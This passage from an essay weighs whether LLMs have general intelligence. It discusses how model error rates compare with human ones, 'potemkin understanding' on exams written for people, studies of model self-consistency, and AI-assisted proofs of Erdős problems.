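Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard reliability as central to the original meaning of AGI. Chen and colleagues reply, in Johnson's summary, that the demand for perfect reliability reflects what companies need to make a profit, and that nobody requires it of a person. A forgetful accountant may lose her job, but nobody would say she lacks general intelligence.

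The reply works for a criterion based on individual people, as long as the system succeeds often enough to show it has the ability. It works less well for the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy as well as ability.

A fair judgment also requires a human error rate for the same task under the same conditions, which many tests lack. Human error rates can be high. In Wunderlich's survey of 10,000 people, more than a quarter chose to walk to the car wash. A critic who treats that answer as proof that a model lacks general intelligence would have to conclude that those people lack it too.

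Error rates alone can mislead, because some errors are easier to notice than others. Suppose a clerk makes mistakes in five of 100 letters and her colleagues catch four of the faulty letters. A model makes mistakes in three of 100, but its letters read so well that the colleagues catch one. The model is more accurate, but the colleagues miss two of its faulty letters and only one of the clerk's. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns of this problem and adds that people may stop checking altogether if AI becomes accurate often enough.

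One commenter on Daily Nous argues that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge is weak, whereas an LLM's errors are completely unpredictable. "Completely" is too strong, since GPT-5 declined to describe nearly all of the invented species. But Kalai and colleagues found that leading models were overconfident, which partly supports the complaint.

Errors are also more dangerous when many people use the same model, even if the average error rate is unchanged. If 1,000 clerks in different offices each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a rule, about ten will get it wrong and the others can correct them. If all the offices use one model that consistently misreads 1% of rules, they will all make the same mistakes. This is a good reason for an industry not to depend on a single model, but it has no bearing on whether that model is intelligent.

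### Exams written for people

A third argument is that a machine may be intelligent in its own way, but exams may not be able to show it. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) developed this argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

An exam can test only a tiny part of what a student needs to know. It works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and good questions can detect them. Suppose students who misunderstand prime numbers think either that every odd number above 1 is prime or that 1 is prime. A teacher then needs to ask only whether 9 is prime and whether 1 is. A student who answers no to both has neither misunderstanding.

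Now suppose a machine calls a number prime if it ends in 3 or 7. It also answers no to both questions, but it would call 27 prime and 11 not prime. No pupil used that rule, so the teacher never thought to test for it.

In slightly simplified notation, let *f\**(*x*) be the correct verdict on whether *x* is an example of a concept, and let *f*(*x*) be the test-taker's verdict. *H* is the set of all the ways in which people understand or misunderstand the concept. A keystone set *K* is a smallest set of questions for which this holds:

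for every *f* in *H*, if *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for all *x* in *K*, then *f* = *f\**

In the example, *K* contains 1 and 9. A test-taker has potemkin understanding if it gives the correct verdict on everything in *K* but its *f* still differs from *f\**. This can't happen to anyone whose understanding belongs to *H*, which is why an exam made for people is a valid test of their understanding. The same exam is valid for a machine only if the machine misunderstands things in the ways people do.

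To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as the keystone and asked seven models to define each concept and then use it. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it answered correctly that the word didn't rhyme.

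The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed an average of 40% of the time both when producing an example and when editing one. Their reported failure rate for judging whether something was an example was 55%, on a scale where 100% means guessing. Because yes-or-no guesses are wrong half the time, this means about 27.5% of their judgments were wrong.

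These figures show that a model's definition of a concept is poor evidence that it can use the concept. It is less clear whether this gap is peculiar to machines. Many students can recite a definition and then fail to apply it. If this is common, a correct definition isn't good evidence of understanding in people either. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same tasks. Some failures may also have had simpler causes. For example, tokens hide the sounds of words as well as their letters, so a model may understand rhyme and still have trouble producing one. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also much older than those behind the claims of autumn 2026.

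Law may provide another case. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (Leiter Reports, 2026), the legal philosopher Brian Leiter writes that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges because they learn from written opinions, which leave out some of a judge's reasons, such as views on economic policy. A bar exam wouldn't reveal this gap. But one reader replied that the gap shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence, and a clever student who had read only the opinions would have it too.

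Testers can reduce their dependence on human patterns by choosing many questions at random. The rule about numbers ending in 3 or 7 is wrong for 19 of the numbers from 1 to 100, so 20 random questions would expose it about 99% of the time. If a system answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, a tester can be about 95% confident that its error rate on that type of question is below 1%. This calculation doesn't depend on how the system reaches its answers, but testers need a complete collection of questions to draw from, and nobody has one for everything a speaker might mean.

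### When a model judges its own work

A tester can also find some misunderstandings without knowing the right answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) asked ten models to produce something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. In one of the 12 tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes the correct answer, then answers the new question. A model might answer the original correctly, rewrite it properly and then choose an option other than "None of the above". In another case, Gemini 2.5 offered the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example, listed its attributes, and then denied that it had all of them.

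The study covered 491 concepts and 3,951 test runs, with models up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Because some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted the agreement rates for chance, as Cohen's κ does.

A model that guesses scores 0, and one that always agrees with itself scores 1. On average, the models scored 0.89 when they judged a single valid example they had produced, but only 0.60 for lists of true examples. In a yes-or-no test, where chance agreement is 50%, a score of 0.60 means the model agreed with itself 80% of the time. When the team repeated 200 runs five times each, 92% of the repeats gave the most common result on average, so random variation probably accounts for only a small part of the disagreement.

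When a model contradicts itself, at least one of its two answers must be wrong. Agreement is much less informative, because a model can apply the same mistaken idea twice. Mancoridis and Hitzig examined this using medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more repeated more of these mistakes. They estimated that, of two models equally accurate on medical exam questions, one whose adjusted agreement was 0.2 higher had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

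That comparison involves only ten models and can't show that consistency causes mistakes. Within a single model, agreement on a medical concept didn't predict how many mistakes the model made about it. Much of the overall link came from one test, in which the model gives a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then judges it. A model that approves almost anything would do well on many of the agreement tests and also overlook missing safety warnings. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency.

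The results support a limited version of the third argument. Some models from 2025 used concepts less consistently than their exam scores would suggest, and asking a model to check itself is a poor way to find out what it has misunderstood. But agreement well above chance on most of the tests is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models only appear to grasp concepts.

### Does a verified proof escape the problem?

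An exam answer is a sign of some further ability, and it can be misleading. Mathematicians want a proof for its own sake, and they can check it without assuming anything about how its author thinks. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model supplied the main logical step, and leading mathematicians verified it. If that step is correct, any strange misunderstandings the model has about other things don't change that.

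A system that finds a long proof in hours or days must be good at choosing what to try. A verified proof alone doesn't show that an intelligent process produced it, because a program could print every possible text, have Lean check each one, and eventually find a proof of any provable theorem. But with 100 characters to choose from, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 characters, far too many for any computer to print.

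The model might also have read the solution somewhere. A paper quoted on Leiter Reports warns that people announced AI solutions to four Erdős problems as new and later found that the solutions duplicated published work. Its researchers also thought the right expert could easily have solved any of the open questions their system answered. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that some Erdős problems stayed open because few people had tried them, and that the models mainly searched through and recombined existing techniques.

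Mathematicians do much of their work by recombining known techniques, so if the criterion compares a system with individual people, recombination is no reason to dismiss a result. When a proof has been verified and nobody can find an earlier solution, copying is a much less plausible explanation of the model's success, which supports step 3 of the argument in *Nature*.

Proving a theorem is weaker evidence of general intelligence in an LLM than in a person. We can safely assume that a mathematician who has proved a famous theorem can also follow a conversation, tell what a colleague wants, notice that a plan won't work and count the mugs on a table. LLMs' abilities are so uneven that testers have to check for each of these separately, even in a model that has proved a theorem.
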